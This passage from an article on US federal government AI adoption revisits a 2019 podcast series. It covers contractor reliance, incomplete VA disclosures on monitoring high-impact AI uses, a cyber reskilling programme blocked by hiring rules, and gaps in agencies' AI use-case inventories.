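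The skills shortage that Walch's guests described has lasted. According to Brookings, just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Agencies instead rely heavily on outside companies, and the sponsor of the 2019 series was advertising to this market. Contractors helped build 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies reported who built them.

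The VA, which Alterovitz had described hopefully, now has 215 of the 445 uses that agencies class as "high-impact", where AI is the main basis for a decision or action with serious effects. OMB requires agencies to report how they test and monitor these systems, but agencies have left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the deployed ones. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the VA had published more about its safeguards the year before. The VA may still have those safeguards, but Walch wanted agencies in 2019 to demonstrate that their decisions are sound, and they can't do that without publishing the evidence.

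### Missing failures

Walch identified the main gap in this kind of interview in the workforce episode, when she said that many people "will talk about successes, but they won't talk about failures", and that failures can teach at least as much. She asked Starr and Koufopoulos about common pitfalls. Starr mentioned disorganised data and a lack of skills, but did not name a project that had gone wrong. Koufopoulos said the playbook drew on failed projects as well as successful ones. No guest in this episode or the next compared an AI tool's results with those of the method it replaced.

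A good example that didn't come up is the Cyber Reskilling Academy, a separate federal scheme Aronson helped oversee that retrained government employees for cybersecurity work. The first round drew over 1,500 applicants for fewer than 50 places, and 25 people from outside IT earned industry certificates in three months, according to FCW's *Lessons of the Cyber Reskilling Academy* (2021). But the graduates struggled to get cybersecurity jobs because federal rules require employees to spend a certain time at one level before moving up. "At the end, could they get hired? No," Aronson said in Federal Times' *Workforce leaders hope to solve cyber reskilling challenges* (2019).

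In the cybersecurity scheme, the teaching went well but the hiring rules got in the way. This matters for the Udacity trial she described to Walch, because listeners could easily have concluded that teaching people the skills was the hard part.

The inventories are only a partial remedy. Agencies had retired about 9% of the uses on the 2025 list, but a tool may be retired because it failed or because a better one replaced it. Some tools were never listed while they were in use. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration had deployed a system by 2021 to catch fraud in pandemic loans and has since dropped it, but did not publish its first inventory until spring 2026. In April 2026, more than six years after Walch's remark about failures, the GAO was still urging agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).
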